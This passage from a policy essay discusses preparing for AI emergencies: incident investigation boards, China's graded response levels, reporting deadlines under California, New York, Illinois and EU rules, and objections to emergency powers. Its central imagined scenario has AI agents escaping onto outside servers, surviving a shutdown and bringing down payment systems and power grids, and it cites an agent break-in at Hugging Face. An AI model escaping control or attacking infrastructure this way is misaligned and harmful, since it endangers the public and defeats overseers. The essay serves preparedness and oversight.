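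A similar board for AI would copy the developer's records in the first hours and publish the basic facts within weeks. Engineers might speak more freely to it than to a prosecutor. Its job would be harder than an air investigator's, because AI agents have no standard equivalent of a flight recorder and a developer may not be able to explain its own model's behaviour. The law would therefore have to require companies to keep records of what their agents do, preferably where the agents cannot alter them.

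The board would also need a secure legal basis. In 2022 the American government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board on roughly this model. In 2024 it blamed a series of security failures at Microsoft for letting Chinese hackers into officials' email. But its legal basis was an executive order, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed its members.

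### China's four levels

China grades emergencies on four levels, from "ordinary" to "especially major". In general, county governments lead the response at the lowest level, cities at the next and provinces at the top two, and the national government steps in when necessary. This settles in advance who is in charge, a question that caused much trouble at Three Mile Island.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* explains that guidelines issued in September 2025 extend the approach to generative AI. They define four levels of severity and ten categories of incident, covering problems such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampered models, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. However, China's AI rules so far deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security, and its measures to prevent a catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

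A graded system also depends on local officials admitting how bad things are. After SARS, China built an online system for reporting infectious diseases directly to Beijing, yet officials in Wuhan still held back early cases of COVID-19. An official whose city had attracted a large AI company might be just as reluctant to report an accident there.

### Reporting deadlines

American states have started to require frontier developers to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The table also includes the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

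| Law | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Up to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | August 2025 |

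New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*), and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The European deadlines come from a voluntary code, which also allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. The AI Act itself requires developers to report "without undue delay", and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing this. A company that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

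The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the number of hours developers have to report it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require actual harm. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If AI agents escaped but had not yet hurt anybody, the developer would have to report it only if the escape fell under the act's deception clause, which is similar to the one in California's law.

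The 72-hour reporting period also starts only when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. OpenAI did not find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after the attack peaked. Legislators would therefore achieve more by requiring companies to monitor for any loss of control and report it than by shortening the deadline to 48 hours.

### The first 72 hours

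Here are two imagined versions of the agent escape, the first without these measures and the second with them. In both, the first sign comes at 4 a.m. on a Monday, card payments start to fail at 6 a.m. and the power goes off at 9 a.m.

If nobody has prepared, an engineer at the developer who notices AI agents on outside computers calls a manager, who calls a lawyer. Nobody is hurt yet, so it is unclear whether the law requires a report. By mid-morning the energy ministry suspects a foreign state, and the army goes on alert. At noon a minister promises the power will be back by evening. By the time she withdraws the promise at 8 p.m., people have emptied the shops that take cash.

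On Tuesday morning the developer tells the government what it knows. Officials spend hours arguing about who can order a shutdown, and then the developer switches off the model for everybody, including hospitals and the engineers repairing the grid. Copies of the agents survive on rented servers. On Wednesday a power company reconnects its control systems too soon, and the agents bring them down again. By Thursday morning two governments are accusing each other, and the developer's computers have automatically deleted some of the records that could settle the dispute.

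With preparation, the engineer has a number to ring, and finding agents on outside computers is enough to trigger a report. By 5 a.m. a duty officer has imposed a three-day restriction on the model. The developer keeps a separate version running for hospitals, as it has practised. Payments and power still fail because the agents had a head start. Officials use the direct line to tell other governments that they suspect runaway agents but are not certain. At 10 a.m. battery radios carry a short message saying that deposits are safe, shops will limit what each customer can buy, and the next bulletin is at noon. Volunteers start visiting residents who rely on medical equipment, using a list the council already has.

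That afternoon investigators copy the developer's records. On Wednesday engineers begin to restore power district by district, checking each control system for remaining agents before they reconnect it.

The blackout might still last most of the week. In this version, preparation avoids the relapse on Wednesday and gains about a day at the start, which matters a great deal to somebody whose ventilator has a few hours of battery.

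The duty officer would sometimes restrict a harmless system. To use invented figures, if each false alarm cost $50 million and catching a real escape a day earlier saved $5 billion, the early trigger would be worth having as long as there were fewer than 100 false alarms for each real one. But staff would probably stop taking the alarms seriously long before there had been 100 false ones.

### Objections to planning

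Emergency powers can outlast the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and moved some of the powers into ordinary law when the state of emergency ended two years later. The national emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis was still in force more than 45 years later. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that the law should limit emergency powers strictly and let courts review their use. Legislatures get used to renewing these powers, which makes an expiry date less effective than it seems. South Africa's constitution has a better rule. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless parliament extends it, and every extension after the first needs the support of 60 per cent of the members. Governments could still act without an emergency law, as the export-control order against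 Anthropic showed.

A second worry is that ready-made laws may favor whoever drafted them. AI companies have more experts and lobbyists than most legislatures, and they are already preparing for the aftermath of an accident. If nobody else writes a draft, theirs may be the only one available. Governments could publish drafts early, so that critics have years to criticize them, and make any emergency law expire unless the legislature passes it again after the investigators report. These steps would reduce the companies' advantage but not remove it.

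The objection closest to Clarke's own work is that planning can make a dangerous activity seem acceptable. Opponents of American civil defence in the 1980s said that evacuation plans made nuclear war look survivable. Jackson (2026) offers a partial reply in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, which is that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so countries will need to cope with them anyway. An honest plan can also expose a danger. Gruetzemacher, for example, says plainly that nobody could recover from some losses of control, and that no response plan would help with those.

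Refusing to plan is sometimes effective, though. In 1983 Suffolk County, on Long Island, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham nuclear plant, and it refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Since the Three Mile Island accident, American rules had made emergency planning a condition of a plant's licence. The dispute lasted years, and Shoreham, which cost nearly $6 billion, never went into commercial operation. AI developers don't need a county's evacuation plan to release a model, so a city that refused to plan for an AI accident would be less prepared and wouldn't stop a release. The case for refusing would be much stronger if governments made a workable emergency plan a condition of releasing the most capable models, because a refusal could then block a release.
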